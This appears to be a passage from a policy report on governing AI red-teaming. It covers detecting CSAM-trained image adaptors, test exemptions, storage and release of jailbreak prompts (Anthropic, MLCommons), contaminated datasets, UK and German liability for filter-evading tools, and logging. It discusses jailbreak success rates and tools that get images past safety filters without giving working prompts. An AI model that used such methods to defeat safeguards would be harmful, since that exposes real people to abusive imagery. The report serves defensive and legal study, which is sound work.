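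These samples are small. Catching 18 out of 18 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 15%, and catching 74 out of 74 with a rate of up to about 4%. Suriyakumar and colleagues present the result as evidence that the categories are separable, and explicitly do not claim near-perfect detection in practice.

The "100 percent accuracy" figure also leaves out false alarms. The method wrongly flagged under 1% of the safe adaptors for the two Stable Diffusion models, but 4.21% for FLUX. It also flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors, although some of those may have been trained on CSAM. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 adaptors a month, of which 100 are made for CSAM. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would flag all 100 and about 1,000 innocent ones, so only one flag in eleven would be right. The platform couldn't check the flags by running the suspect adaptors to see what they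 make, because the law forbids that.

I would still count this as the most useful technical advance here, if the aim is to decide which files deserve a closer look.

 Without it, CivitAI has had to rely on users and outsiders to report harmful models after people have already downloaded them.

In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute describe a method that reads an adaptor's file, without running the model, and extracts the main direction in which the adaptor pushes the model's output. They trained it on lawful stand-ins, chiefly adaptors made from synthetic faces of children, teenagers and adults. It separated the age groups with a score of 0.993, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, and made no confident mistakes on 627 adaptors that had nothing to do with age. But they never tested it on a CSAM adaptor,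 so nobody yet knows whether it would detect one.

Both methods need the adaptor's file, so an outsider can't use them on a hosted product such as ChatGPT. They test what somebody trained the adaptor to do. They don't show whether a general model that nobody has specialised for abuse would produce CSAM if a user found the right words. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave that question to further research.

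| Method | Who can use it | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text refusals | Anyone with permission to test, after checking local law | Whether a chatbot declines a written request | How an image generator behaves |
| Filter with the generator disconnected | The developer | Whether the filter blocks a request | What happens if a request gets through |
| Component concepts, tested apart | Anyone with permission to test | Whether the model has both ingredients | Whether safeguards stop it combining them |
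| Internal readings (Suriyakumar and colleagues) | Whoever lawfully holds the model and adaptor | Whether someone specialised the adaptor for CSAM | General models and combinations of adaptors |
| File analysis (Africa and colleagues) | Whoever lawfully holds the adaptor | What subject someone trained the adaptor on | Proof that it works on real CSAM adaptors |
| Direct test | In the UK, an authorised tester once regulations allow it | Whether the product makes the material | Little, but it creates the material |

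### Would an exemption shelter offenders?

The case for an exemption is that a developer can test the filter, the ingredients and the adaptors and still not know whether the finished product will make CSAM for a determined user. Offenders with a copy of an open model can find out at home, so the law mainly stops testing by the people who would fix the problem.

The main fear is that an offender could pose as a safety researcher. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to a company's employees and contractors. This would exclude people working alone who claim their images are for research, but not an offender who gets a job on the testing team. It would also exclude academics and charities unless a company hired them, so the public would depend on developers to test their own products.

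The UK's design deals with impostors better because testers need approval before the test, so someone caught with illegal images can't become an authorised tester afterwards. But requiring approval creates a bottleneck. If authorisations are slow or expensive, large companies will get them and small developers won't. A minister may also hesitate to approve a critic of a company the government wants to attract.

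An exemption also doesn't remove the risk of a leak or of harm to reviewers and any real child the images resemble. These risks justify strict conditions on storage and staff, and using direct tests only when other methods can't answer the question, but not a complete ban, given how much of this material offenders already make. On balance, prior authorisation of named testers looks safer than a general defence that anyone can raise in court.

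Some child-safety groups think that permitting testing does not go far enough. When the UK government announced its plan in November 2025, the children's charity NSPCC welcomed it but argued that testing should be mandatory for AI developers. The testing defence does not require companies to test their models, so a company that does not want to know the results can choose not to apply for permission.

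The charity has a point, since the companies most in need of testing are the least likely to volunteer. But a duty to test shouldn't come before the legal protection, or developers would be legally required to commit a crime. It also shouldn't require every developer to generate the material. A duty to assess the risk and show the evidence would let most developers use filter and component tests, and leave direct testing to a small number of authorised specialists.

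### The rule for a general-purpose tool

A general-purpose red-teaming tool is a bad place for this work. Storing results for a team to share, as PyRIT does, is exactly wrong for material that is illegal to possess, and the maker can't check which country's law applies to each operator. The tool's usage policy should therefore contain a flat ban:

> Do not use this tool to request, generate or try to generate sexual images of anyone who is, or appears to be, under 18, whether real or invented. There is no exception for research.

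A blanket research exemption, like the one in Ai2's guidelines, could lead an operator to think that good motives make the test legal. A specialist with official authorisation should use a separate system built to meet the conditions of that authorisation.

The tool's maker should follow the policy by leaving prompts for this category out of the image and video tests. Any test of adult nudity should specify subjects who are unmistakably adults. If an illegal image appears anyway, the operator should stop the run and at once ask a lawyer or the designated contact how to report it. The operator should not copy the image or send it to a colleague for a second opinion.

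## How should attack prompts, outputs and personal data be stored and shared?

An operator should publish a test's method and overall results, restrict the prompts and outputs to people who need them, and delete personal data as soon as the test no longer requires it. These materials need separate rules because a rule strict enough to protect a volunteer's photograph would be too strict for a table of scores.

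### What a test leaves behind

The imaginary retailer hired someone to send its new chatbot up to 5,000 prompts. When the test ends, the tester has the prompts, the chatbot's replies, a score for each reply, and logs showing when each request went out and from which account. The tester may also have personal information, such as a volunteer's consent form or a real customer's address that the chatbot revealed.

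The table lists suggested handling for each kind of material. Its time limits are starting points, because a contract or local law may set different ones.

| Material | What a leak could do | Who should have access | When to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompts | Let anyone reuse the ones that worked, on this product or another with the same weakness | Named testers and the engineers fixing the flaw | When nobody needs them for retesting; check once a year |
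| Outputs | Spread the harmful text or image, and hurt anyone it shows or names | Named testers and as few reviewers as possible | 30 days after a retest confirms the fix; sooner if a volunteer withdraws |
| Scores | Show attackers which systems and safeguards are weakest | The project team; the public, once combined | No fixed limit |
| Logs | Expose accounts, access keys and the target's hidden instructions | One or two administrators | Cancel the keys when the test ends; delete the rest after a year |
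| Data about people | Identify volunteers, testers or strangers | One named person, who stores it apart from the outputs | Strangers' data at once; volunteers' photos when the test ends; consent forms once nobody could challenge the test |

Illegal images need separate treatment, because the operator has to take legal advice before doing anything with them.

Logs are sensitive, but they are also evidence that the tester kept to the authorisation. The operator should therefore keep them longer than the outputs, without copying the outputs into them. For example, a log can record that prompt 3,112 drew a harmful reply without including the reply.

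An operator who uses PyRIT can share only the scores and keep the rest of the database encrypted on a server. Encryption protects the data if someone steals a laptop or sends a backup to the wrong place, but a colleague who has the key can still read it. Each person therefore needs their own login, and the server should record who opened which files.

Encryption can also help with deletion. Deleting a file often leaves copies in backups, but if each test's data is encrypted with its own key, the operator can destroy that key and make every encrypted copy unreadable. This won't affect copies that a team member has already decrypted and saved elsewhere, or those held by another company, such as the provider of a hosted model that scored the replies.

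### Removing personal details

Before Anthropic published its 38,961 attacks in 2022, it had to remove personal information from them. Some crowdworkers had tried to get the model to reveal such information, and the transcripts contained addresses, phone numbers, and passport and social security numbers. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) describe a filter that searched for text in the typical formats of these details. They removed every conversation it flagged and checked a sample by hand.

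Some of the details the model generated were fictitious. The researchers checked one address and found that it didn't exist, but still redacted it when they printed the conversation in their paper. Redacting even fictitious details is a sensible rule, because an invented address can belong to somebody by chance, and checking thousands of them would mean looking up many private people.

The filter's address pattern looked for a US state abbreviation followed by a five-digit code, so it would have missed an address in London. Names have no fixed format, so pattern matching can't find them reliably. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that some personal information may remain in the published data.

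The dataset also gives each crowdworker a number, which lets researchers see that about 50 of the roughly 300 workers wrote around 80% of the attacks. But anyone who recognised a friend's conversation could use the number to find everything else that friend wrote. An operator who doesn't need to link conversations should leave the number out.

Anthropic had told the workers that it might publish their transcripts without names, and had asked them not to include their own details. Anyone else named in a conversation had no such warning. For a small release, software should search for patterns and names, and then someone should read every item before publication. Reading all 38,961 conversations would be hard, which is a good reason to publish fewer.

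### Limiting what reviewers see

Ganguli and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on safety at large technology companies, and used their advice to protect the reviewers who read and labelled the attacks. Reviewers saw a preview of each transcript and could skip it. Anthropic paid them at least $20 an hour and set no quota, because quotas add stress. It also gave the work to a small group who shared a chat channel with the researchers, rather than to hundreds of people working in isolation.

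The reviewers seemed to cope well. In 49 survey responses from 15 people, the average rating for feeling upset was 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 4. This is weak evidence, because the responses came in sporadically and the reviewers were answering the company that paid them. They were also reading text, so we can infer little from the survey about people who have to look at realistic sexual or violent images.

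The most reliable protection is to show people less of this material, but that can make the results less accurate. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) used human labels to check an automatic judge. Nine people labelled the same 40 responses and mostly agreed on which were unsafe, so the team used a single reviewer for the other 819. This avoided thousands of extra readings, but the team acknowledges that relying on one person's labels limits how accurate the judge can be.

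For most tests, software can sort the clear cases, while people review the uncertain ones and a small random sample of the rest to catch the software's mistakes. Images can first appear small, blurred and in grey, and the reviewer can choose whether to see more. Lian and colleagues set a one-minute minimum viewing time for their annotators, which was reasonable for altered eyebrows but would be a terrible rule for pictures that degrade people.

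### Anthropic's open release in 2022

Anthropic put the filtered attacks on GitHub for anyone to download. The crowdworkers cost at least $60,000, and Ganguli and colleagues estimated that engineering and computing brought the total to at least ten times that. Few academics could have paid for such a dataset, but any of them could use this one to build filters or study which attacks worked.

The researchers also listed reasons not to publish. Somebody could use the data to train a deliberately harmful model or to find flaws in products already in use. Readers might find the material upsetting, and journalists might pick out the worst examples, creating bad press for Anthropic. In the document that accompanies the data, the researchers ask people to use it only for research and not to train more harmful models, but they don't require anyone to sign an agreement.

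They consulted academics and representatives of three other companies, who generally favoured release. They still felt they had decided "in a vacuum" and wanted a neutral forum where developers could discuss such questions.

The decision looks reasonable for its time. The most common kinds of attack that reviewers labelled involved discrimination, hate speech and incitement to violence, and the models were much less capable than today's. A similar archive of successful attacks on a 2026 model could contain working malicious code or competent advice on weapons, so the 2022 release isn't a good precedent for publishing one.

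### What MLCommons publishes and withholds

MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks, took a much more restrictive approach in October 2026. Its Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0 tests eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model first receives 264 "seed" prompts that make harmful requests in plain words, 24 for each of 11 hazards such as violent crime, hate and privacy. It then receives versions of these prompts disguised with known jailbreaks.

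On average, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% for the plain requests to 18.65% for the disguised ones. MLCommons calls the difference, 7.57 percentage points, the "resilience gap". The gap was about 21 points for the three smaller models, but three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses to the disguised requests. Maple and colleagues don't know whether those three resisted the jailbreaks or failed to understand them.

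MLCommons publishes:

- the names of the models, with an overall grade and resilience gap for each
- results for each hazard and each broad type of attack, averaged across the models
- the scoring rules and the automatic judge's measured error rates

It withholds the specific jailbreaks, the disguised prompts, the code, the judge's internal instructions, and each model's results for individual hazards and types of attack. This is still more open than version 0.5, released in 2025, for which MLCommons didn't name the models.

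MLCommons took the seed prompts from a set it had already published, so it is protecting the way they are disguised. Secrecy also influenced its choice of models. Using open-weight models let it control who kept copies of the prompts and avoid companies whose terms might forbid the test. But it chose from models available through a hosting company, Together AI, so its control also depends on how that company handles customers' data.

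MLCommons can't recall a published result, so it judges each release by the worst realistic harm rather than the expected harm. It asks how severe and widespread that harm could be and whether anyone could reverse it. It also considers whether the content has a lawful use, how sophisticated the likely attackers are, and whether they lack information or something harder to get, such as materials.

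These questions led MLCommons to different plans for two very sensitive hazards. For indiscriminate weapons, where a lack of specialist knowledge holds attackers back, it expects never to publish anything more detailed than averages across models. It considered the same secrecy for child sexual exploitation, but child-safety experts advised that results for each model would help organisations that respond to abuse, so it now plans to publish those in future versions.

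MLCommons keeps the full evidence, including prompts and responses, for "authorized auditors and researchers under controlled conditions". So far, this access has included a review of the attack code by one of its member organisations. That is better than no review, but a member isn't independent, and the paper doesn't explain how outsiders could qualify for access.

Keeping everything for auditors also conflicts with deleting outputs early. A smaller operator could set a date for the audit and delete the outputs once it is done, instead of storing them indefinitely in case somebody asks for them.

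### Why 24 prompts are too few

MLCommons also withheld the detailed results because they weren't accurate enough. A member organisation had suggested publishing results this sensitive only with margins of error. MLCommons adopted the rule but found that version 1.0 couldn't meet it for any hazard.

If a model gives unsafe responses to about 20% of 24 independent prompts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 36%. The standard error, which measures how much such a result varies by chance, is the square root of 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 24, or about 8 percentage points. The 95% margin is 1.96 times that, or about 16 points either way.

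With only 24 prompts per hazard, one model could score 10% and another 30% by chance even if they were equally safe, and a newspaper would report the second as three times as dangerous. Cutting the margin of error to 5 percentage points would take about 246 prompts per hazard, roughly ten times as many. MLCommons gets more responses by applying several jailbreaks to each prompt, but these are variations on the same 24 requests, so they add less information than new requests would.

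The calculation also assumes that the judge is always right. In the sample people checked, it passed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. If it had flagged safe responses at that rate throughout the benchmark, even a perfectly safe model would have scored about 38% unsafe. The measured average under attack was only 18.65%, so the judge must have behaved quite differently on the benchmark than on the checked sample.

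The checked responses may have been unusually hard to classify. Either way, nobody can use the published error rates to correct the published results, and an outsider would need the responses to find out what happened.

### The case for open release

JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark, requires researchers who submit an attack to publish its prompts. Anyone can then rerun the attack, check the scoring for mistakes, or use the prompts to train a filter.

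MLCommons has benefited from this kind of openness. It took its jailbreaks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions. It sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates that the original researchers had reported, partly because they had defined success differently. Some counted any response that wasn't a refusal, while others required the model to do what the attacker wanted. Outsiders can't check MLCommons's figures in the same way unless it gives them access.

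A determined attacker could find many of the jailbreaks elsewhere, since MLCommons didn't invent any of them. Publishing its prompts would still save that attacker some work, because MLCommons tried several settings for each jailbreak and kept the settings that worked best. Maple and colleagues don't measure how much work.

I think the stronger argument for secrecy is that developers who had the prompts could cheat by training their models to refuse those exact prompts. The models would then score better without being any safer. This could also happen by accident if the prompts ended up in a large training dataset. A public benchmark may therefore stop being useful quite quickly, whereas a private one can last longer.

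On balance, MLCommons is right to keep its current prompts private, but it should open its audits to people outside its membership. It could also publish old prompts for the less dangerous hazards when a new version replaces them. Researchers could then check past results, and developers would gain little by training on prompts that are no longer in use.

A company testing its own product has a simpler choice because it isn't ranking competitors. After fixing a flaw and telling any affected model developer, it can describe the type of attack and give a harmless example. Other testers can learn from that without being given a ready-made attack prompt.

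### What gated releases require

Some researchers share sensitive datasets only with people who apply. Young and Moody (2026), in *A Validated Prompt Bank for Malicious Code Generation*, plan to do this with 1,554 prompts that ask a model to write harmful software. The table compares their terms with those of other releases.

| Release | Who qualifies | What users agree to | Can the maker revoke access? |
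|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's attacks (Ganguli and colleagues) | Anyone | Nothing to sign; a request to use the data for research | No |
| Altered photos of faces (Lian and colleagues) | Vetted academic researchers and institutions | A signed agreement that bans malicious content and identifying the people shown | Yes, on any evidence of misuse |
| Prompts for malicious code (Young and Moody) | "Bona fide researchers" who ask | The source datasets' terms; no signed agreement mentioned | Not stated |
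| MLCommons's withheld evidence (Maple and colleagues) | Authorised auditors and trusted researchers | Unspecified "controlled conditions" | Not stated |

Lian and colleagues set the clearest terms, and only theirs protect the people in the data by forbidding users to identify them. They also say they screened out photos of minors. Young and Moody's phrase "bona fide researchers" leaves much to the judgment of whoever answers the requests, though they list the kinds of work they have in mind, such as measuring how often models refuse.

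All of Young and Moody's prompts come from four datasets that others had already published, so an attacker could get them from the originals. Their gate restricts access only to a cleaned and labelled collection. They do more for the original authors, who get 14 days to review the release before it opens and can later ask for their prompts to be removed under a 30-day commitment.

Revoking access doesn't remove the copies that users already have. In February 2023, Meta offered its LLaMA language model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted a copy on the forum 4chan, which Meta couldn't get back. One case can't show how often restricted material leaks, and LLaMA was a model rather than a dataset, but a file of prompts is far smaller and just as easy to copy.

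A maker can avoid handing out copies by letting researchers analyse the data on its own server and take away only the results. Maple and colleagues suggest secure evidence repositories for this sort of review. If the maker has to send a file, it can add a few invented prompts, different for each recipient, so that it can trace a leaked copy.

The agreement should name everyone who will use the data, forbid them to pass it on, and set a date for deleting it. It should also require them to report a leak immediately.

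### Checking a dataset before using it

Operators also receive data from other people, and some widely used image datasets have contained CSAM. In December 2023, Stanford researchers found it in LAION-5B, a public dataset of billions of images that developers had used to train image generators. They mainly used tools such as PhotoDNA, which compares a digital fingerprint of each image with those of known abuse images (Stanford Internet Observatory, *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*). They reported the web addresses of the images they found to child-protection organisations in the US and Canada.

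In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, a charity, found a similar problem in NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images used to build software that detects nudity. This matters for red teaming because such software can score an image generator's output. The charity's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abusive material involving minors. More than 120 showed identified or known victims. The charity didn't search for abuse images it hadn't seen before, so the real number may be higher.

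NudeNet had been available on a file-sharing site for academics since June 2019. The charity found more than 250 academic works that had cited it, used it, or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 works it examined more closely, 13 had used the images and 29 had relied on the classifier. Many researchers had therefore handled the dataset or depended on it for years before anyone publicly warned about it.

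Looking through a sample would have been a poor check. About one image in a thousand was abusive, so someone who opened 100 at random would have had roughly a 90% chance of seeing none. Anyone who did find one would have had to view it.

Mark Russo, the independent developer who prompted the charity's review, discovered the problem by accident while using NudeNet to test an app that detects nude images on a user's own device. He unzipped the dataset into his Google Drive, and Google suspended his accounts. 404 Media's *A Developer Accidentally Found CSAM in AI Data* reports that Russo alerted the right organisations, which led to the dataset's removal, but still couldn't get into his accounts for months.

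An operator should therefore check an image dataset before downloading it, and certainly before uploading it to a cloud service. They should first find out where the images came from and whether the distributor has had them matched against known abuse material. If the distributor can't answer, the operator should choose another dataset or ask an organisation with the authority to check this one. Independent developers like Russo usually can't do the matching themselves because they can't get the lists of known images.

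Matching finds only images that have already been identified, so it misses new ones, including any a model has just generated. Thorn's *Protect your AI model from misuse* (2025) recommends adding software that predicts whether an unfamiliar image is abusive and flags it for review. Thorn sells both kinds of tool, so it has an interest in the advice, but they do detect different images. Thorn also recommends keeping pictures of children apart from adult sexual material in training data, which makes sense for test sets too.

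Anyone who passes a dataset on should repeat the check, because the lists of known images grow. They should include a record of where the data came from, when it was checked and with what tool, and give users a way to report illegal material. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection also wants university ethics boards to ask about source data before approving a project. A company without an ethics board can give that job to whoever signs off the test, and refuse any image dataset that comes without this record.

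## Who is responsible for what a red-teaming tool produces?

The operator usually bears the most responsibility, because they choose the target, the prompts and what happens to the results. But one party's responsibility doesn't cancel another's. The operator's employer, the tool maker, the target's developer and the website that hosts the tool can each be liable for their own part in the same output.

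Suppose a security firm hired to attack an image generator uploaded a photo of a local newsreader, and a public red-teaming tool got a realistic nude image of her past the generator's filter.

### What each party controls and can foresee

The firm's tester had the most control. He chose her photo, started the run, could see the results as they arrived and could have stopped it at any time. The offence of creating an intimate deepfake in England and Wales covers someone who "intentionally creates" the image, as quoted by the law firm Mills & Reeve, so he can't blame the tool for doing what he set it up to do. Automation does make accidents more likely. If he asked for a picture of her reading the news and the generator produced a nude instead, he probably lacked the necessary intention. That argument is much weaker if he saw the first nude and let the other 200 prompts run.

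A tester's employer decides which tests to run, who approves them and where to store the results. It can foresee most problems by reading the test plan. Employers generally have to compensate people whom staff wrong in the course of their work, and they now face a criminal risk as well. According to Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes companies and partnerships liable for any crime that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority. The earlier rule covered only certain economic crimes. If the firm's head of testing ordered an illegal nude image, the firm could be guilty too. A junior tester acting alone wouldn't trigger this rule, so the firm has a good reason to put its instructions in writing.

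The tool maker controls the design, default settings and documentation, but mostly loses that control on release. It can foresee that somebody will try the tool on a real woman, especially after the Grok episode, though not that they will pick this newsreader. Its legal position is the least settled of the five and depends heavily on how it released the tool.

The generator's developer controls the training, the filter and the customer accounts. If it has already paid people to look for flaws, it can foresee failures better than anyone else. The UK's new offence of supplying an intimate-image generator can apply to models as well as to apps, websites and bots (Hanson and Levitt (2026), in *Letter from Lord Hanson and Baroness Levitt to Lord Davies*). A developer charged with it would need to show that it took all reasonable steps against misuse, and a red-team report that it had commissioned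 and ignored would badly damage that defence. A developer that never tested its filter would also struggle to make that defence, though some developers may conclude that it is safer not to know about flaws.

Parliament has so far declined to go further. In March 2026, the House of Lords voted 145 to 121 against an amendment from Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, that would have required online services to assess whether people could use them to create CSAM. The government argued that the amendment would duplicate existing regulation and create legal uncertainty, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

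The website that hosts the tool is the least involved in making the picture, and usually can't foresee what millions of uploads contain. Under the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, a host doesn't commit the generator offence by storing a user's file if it didn't know what the file was and promptly removes or blocks it after finding out. A credible complaint can therefore expose the host to liability if it doesn't act promptly. The exemption covers storing other people's files, so a company that hosts its own tool, or runs an uploaded model as a service for customers, can't safely rely on it.

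### Why "users bear all responsibility" protects the maker so little

Makers of security tools often add a notice that users bear all responsibility for what they do with the tools. If a user accepted the notice as part of a contract or licence, it may stop that user from suing the maker. If the user also promised to cover the maker's losses, the maker may be able to recover some money, provided it can find the user and the user can pay.

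The newsreader never accepted the notice, so it can't remove any claim she has against the maker. It doesn't bind a prosecutor either, because Parliament decides what counts as a crime. A maker and a user can't agree between themselves that only one of them committed the crime.

*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026) examined how German law treats people who provide image models that others use to make CSAM. It concluded that terms of use forbidding this don't shield the provider from criminal liability. A prosecutor could even cite the terms as evidence that the provider foresaw the crime and accepted the risk.

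Deleting the warning for that reason would be a mistake. Honest users need to know the rules, and an experienced developer would find it hard to claim ignorance even without it. The warning is most damaging to the maker when it is the only precaution, because it then shows that the maker saw the problem and did nothing else about it.

### The UK offence of supplying an intimate-image generator

Since 29 June 2026, it has been a crime in England and Wales to make, adapt, supply or offer a tool for generating fake intimate images. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* created this offence alongside the one for child sexual abuse image-generators. As with that offence, the tool can be a program, a service or perhaps a file of prompts, and "facilitating" the creation of the images is enough. Merely possessing a tool for generating fake intimate images isn't an offence.

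The maximum sentence is three years in prison. Anyone sentenced to at least 12 months can also become subject to the notification rules for sex offenders. If a company commits the offence with the consent or connivance of a director, manager, company secretary or similar officer, that person is also guilty. The same applies to whoever manages an unincorporated association, which could include some volunteer software projects. The offence also covers UK nationals and UK organisations that act abroad, so moving the download page to another country does not protect them.

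Prosecutors must prove that the defendant made, adapted, supplied or offered the tool. They must also prove that a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the defendant did so for use as a generator. The defendant's private intentions are not decisive. The Home Office and Ministry of Justice's human rights memorandum, *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026), describes this as a strict liability offence.

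Ministers gave different accounts of how far the clause extends. In January 2026, before the government had published it, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that it would exclude general-purpose tools not designed "solely or principally" for non-consensual images (Parallel Parliament, *Social Media*, 2026). In March, Baroness Levitt introduced the clause and said it would cover a tool made or supplied for this use "irrespective of whether that is a primary purpose" (Westminster Brief, *Crime and Policing Bill*, 2026). The Act contains neither phrase. English judges can sometimes consult ministers' statements when a law is ambiguous, but here each side could quote one. Levitt's would probably carry more weight because she was presenting the actual clause.

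Kidron complained in the same debate that the offence would miss general-purpose software whose maker hadn't bothered to add protections. Levitt replied that the law very rarely criminalises accidents, which is hard to reconcile with her own department's talk of strict liability. A red-teaming tool raises a different difficulty, because its maker may be very careful but has deliberately built something to defeat a safeguard.

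Defendants have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool to make intimate images without consent. The government's justification for putting this burden on defendants is that they know what steps they took and can demonstrate them. The Act also provides defences for the security services, for Ofcom's online safety work, and for anything done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. It has no defence for research as such, and the UK's planned testing defence doesn't currently cover this offence.

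### A tool that gets past a nudity filter

Suppose a small company in Leeds publishes a free tool that tests whether an image model's nudity filter can withstand attack. The founder wants developers to fix their filters, but within a month strangers are using it to make nude images of women they know.

The offence can apply to a program. This one doesn't make the images itself, but it makes them easier to get, and a prosecutor could argue that this facilitates their creation. It is harder to predict what a reasonable person would think the company supplied it for. Documentation written for developers suggests that it was for testing. But a successful test produces the sort of image that worried Parliament, so a jury might decide that the tool was supplied both for testing and for making such images.

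The company would then have to prove that it took all reasonable steps. It can do little about copies people have already downloaded, so its choices at release matter most.

| Choice | Likely to help the maker | Likely to hurt the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Instructions for testing your own model | A promise to "uncensor" other people's models |
| Examples | Invented adults, with the results hidden | Before-and-after pictures of a celebrity |
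| Photos it accepts | A fixed set of invented test faces | Any photo the user uploads |
| Results | Reports a pass or fail and discards the image | Saves full-size pictures |
| Access | Known developers who have agreed to terms | Anonymous public download |
| Response to misuse | Investigates, and withdraws the tool if necessary | Leaves the tool up and points to the disclaimer |

These are predictions from the wording of the Act, because no court has decided what "all reasonable steps" means for software that anyone can copy and change. If the tool is open source, a user can delete the restriction on photos and publish the result. That user would be the more obvious defendant, having adapted and supplied a generator. A court could still hold that the Leeds company should have kept the tool on its own server, where nobody could remove the restriction. It could also accept that open publication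 is normal in security work and that it was unreasonable to expect a small company to run a server.

The founder might also argue that the company supplied the tool to prevent crime. This sounds convincing if the company sent it to a developer who will repair the filter, but much less so if it offered the tool to anyone on the internet. Courts have also yet to settle whether this argument succeeds, or whether defeating a filter counts as "facilitating" an image that another company's model creates.

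If the company released the tool in May 2026, it didn't commit this offence at the time. But it may have committed the offence if it left the download up after 29 June, because it was then still offering to supply the tool.

### When German law makes a provider liable

The German analysis by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues starts from a hypothetical case in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and makes CSAM with it. The team then varied details such as the model's safeguards and whether the provider released it as a download or a service. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars assessed the cases, each pair working separately, before the whole team resolved the disagreements.

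One analysis of German criminal law found that the user is normally the main offender, and that the provider may be guilty of aiding and abetting. The law punishes individuals, not companies, so the provider could be an independent developer, a researcher or a company's legal representative. Carelessness isn't enough for a conviction, but a provider who recognises the risk of misuse and accepts it may have the required intent. Technical expertise makes it harder for providers to claim they trusted that nobody would misuse the model.

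A provider is unlikely to be charged with aiding and abetting if state-of-the-art safeguards reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates. Missing or outdated safeguards can suggest that the provider accepted the risk. For a downloadable model, the relevant date is when the user downloads it, not when the provider published it. A researcher could upload a model with excellent safeguards in 2026, move to another job, and still be exposed to criminal liability when somebody downloads it in 2029. Permanent research archives make this worse because the researcher may be unable to update or remove the file.

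If a third party modifies the model, liability moves mainly to whoever changed it last, though the original developer may still be liable. Advertising a model for generating nudity makes intent easier to prove. Hosting it outside Germany doesn't guarantee protection, because German prosecutors can pursue CSAM offences committed abroad by foreigners.

Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise providers to host their models instead of offering downloads, so they can update safeguards and stop misuse. This is sensible advice for avoiding prosecution but would be a bad general rule for research, since outsiders learn a lot from models they can run on their own machines. The team acknowledges that current law may unintentionally criminalise researchers who share open-weight models.

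The analysis is about models and doesn't consider the makers of red-teaming tools. A tool maker might face less legal risk because the tool contains no image generator, or more because software that defeats a safeguard plays a more direct part in the crime than the model that had the safeguard. The team also recommends red teaming as one of the measures that reduce a provider's risk, so the same tool could help protect a model's developer from legal action while exposing its own maker to it.

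All of this is legal interpretation, and other German lawyers might disagree. The team knew of no pending criminal case against an AI provider, but it describes an uncomfortable precedent from 1998, when a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had accessed CSAM through its service. A higher court overturned the conviction the following year, but legislation didn't clarify German providers' position until 2007.

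### Records that connect an output to a person

If the newsreader's picture appears online, somebody will need records to work out which test produced it. A developer or tool maker who took every reasonable step has a defence, but without written records they have no good way to prove it in court.

Tools such as garak already save the prompts and replies. That isn't enough, because a list of prompts doesn't identify who approved them. For each run, the operator should record:

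- **Owner:** one named person who answers for the run, even if a team or an AI agent carried it out.
- **Authorisation:** the reference number of the signed permission, and of the consent form for any real person's likeness.
- **Versions:** the exact versions and settings of the tool, the target and any model that scored the results. A hosted model can change while keeping the same name, so the date matters too.
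- **Identifiers:** a number for each prompt and each output, so that anyone investigating can match them.
- **Fingerprint:** a cryptographic hash of each output.

If the firm finds a suspicious picture, it can compute the picture's hash and look for a match. This works only for exact copies, since cropping the picture or taking a screenshot changes the hash. Other kinds of image fingerprint tolerate small changes, but they sometimes match different pictures that look alike.

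Outputs should be labelled as test material. An image could carry a visible strip with the words "AI test image" and the run number, repeated in the filename and metadata. Websites often remove metadata from uploaded pictures, while a visible strip survives a screenshot but can be cropped out. The operator should add the label after scoring, in case it affects the score. A label helps a colleague who opens the wrong folder and gives a platform a starting point for investigating a leak, but it doesn't make an illegal image legal and would be little comfort to the newsreader.

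A tester who can edit the log can rewrite it after a complaint. To guard against this, the tester can send the client a hash of the finished log at the end of each day. The hash doesn't reveal the log's contents, but both sides can use it later to check whether anyone has changed them.

### Do detailed logs create a new privacy risk?

A full log of a red-teaming tool's use could reveal which employee made which degrading picture, who volunteered their face, and which prompts worked. A manager might use it to count how many prompts each tester gets through in an hour. Testers may also worry that a prosecutor will read it, which is a reasonable fear, because the log can be used as evidence against them as well as in their defense.

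Most of this risk comes from the content of the prompts and outputs, which the operator should already be keeping out of the log. The log can identify the owner by a staff number, while someone outside the team keeps the list of names. For volunteers, a random number is safer than a hash of their name, because anyone who suspects that a particular person took part can hash that person's name and look for it in the log.

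After a prompt and its output are deleted, the log still links the output to a run, an owner and a permission. But nobody can reread the prompt to check whether the tester asked for a nude or got one by accident. A short note can record this ("asked for a clothed portrait; result was nude"), and the operator should pause deletion if there is a complaint.

Keeping every output just in case is also legally risky. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues explain that under German law, a provider isn't criminally liable for storing users' illegal images if it doesn't know about them, but must remove or block them without delay once it does. A red team would struggle to claim that it didn't know what its tool had produced, because its job is to review the results.

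## Where should flaws, misuse and illegal content be reported?

A tester should report a flaw to the target's developer, misuse of a tool to the tool's maker, and an illegal image to a hotline or the police. If a test harms somebody, the tester should tell that person too. Policies often combine these reports, which is risky because sending a developer a report that helps repair a filter can be a crime if an illegal image is attached.

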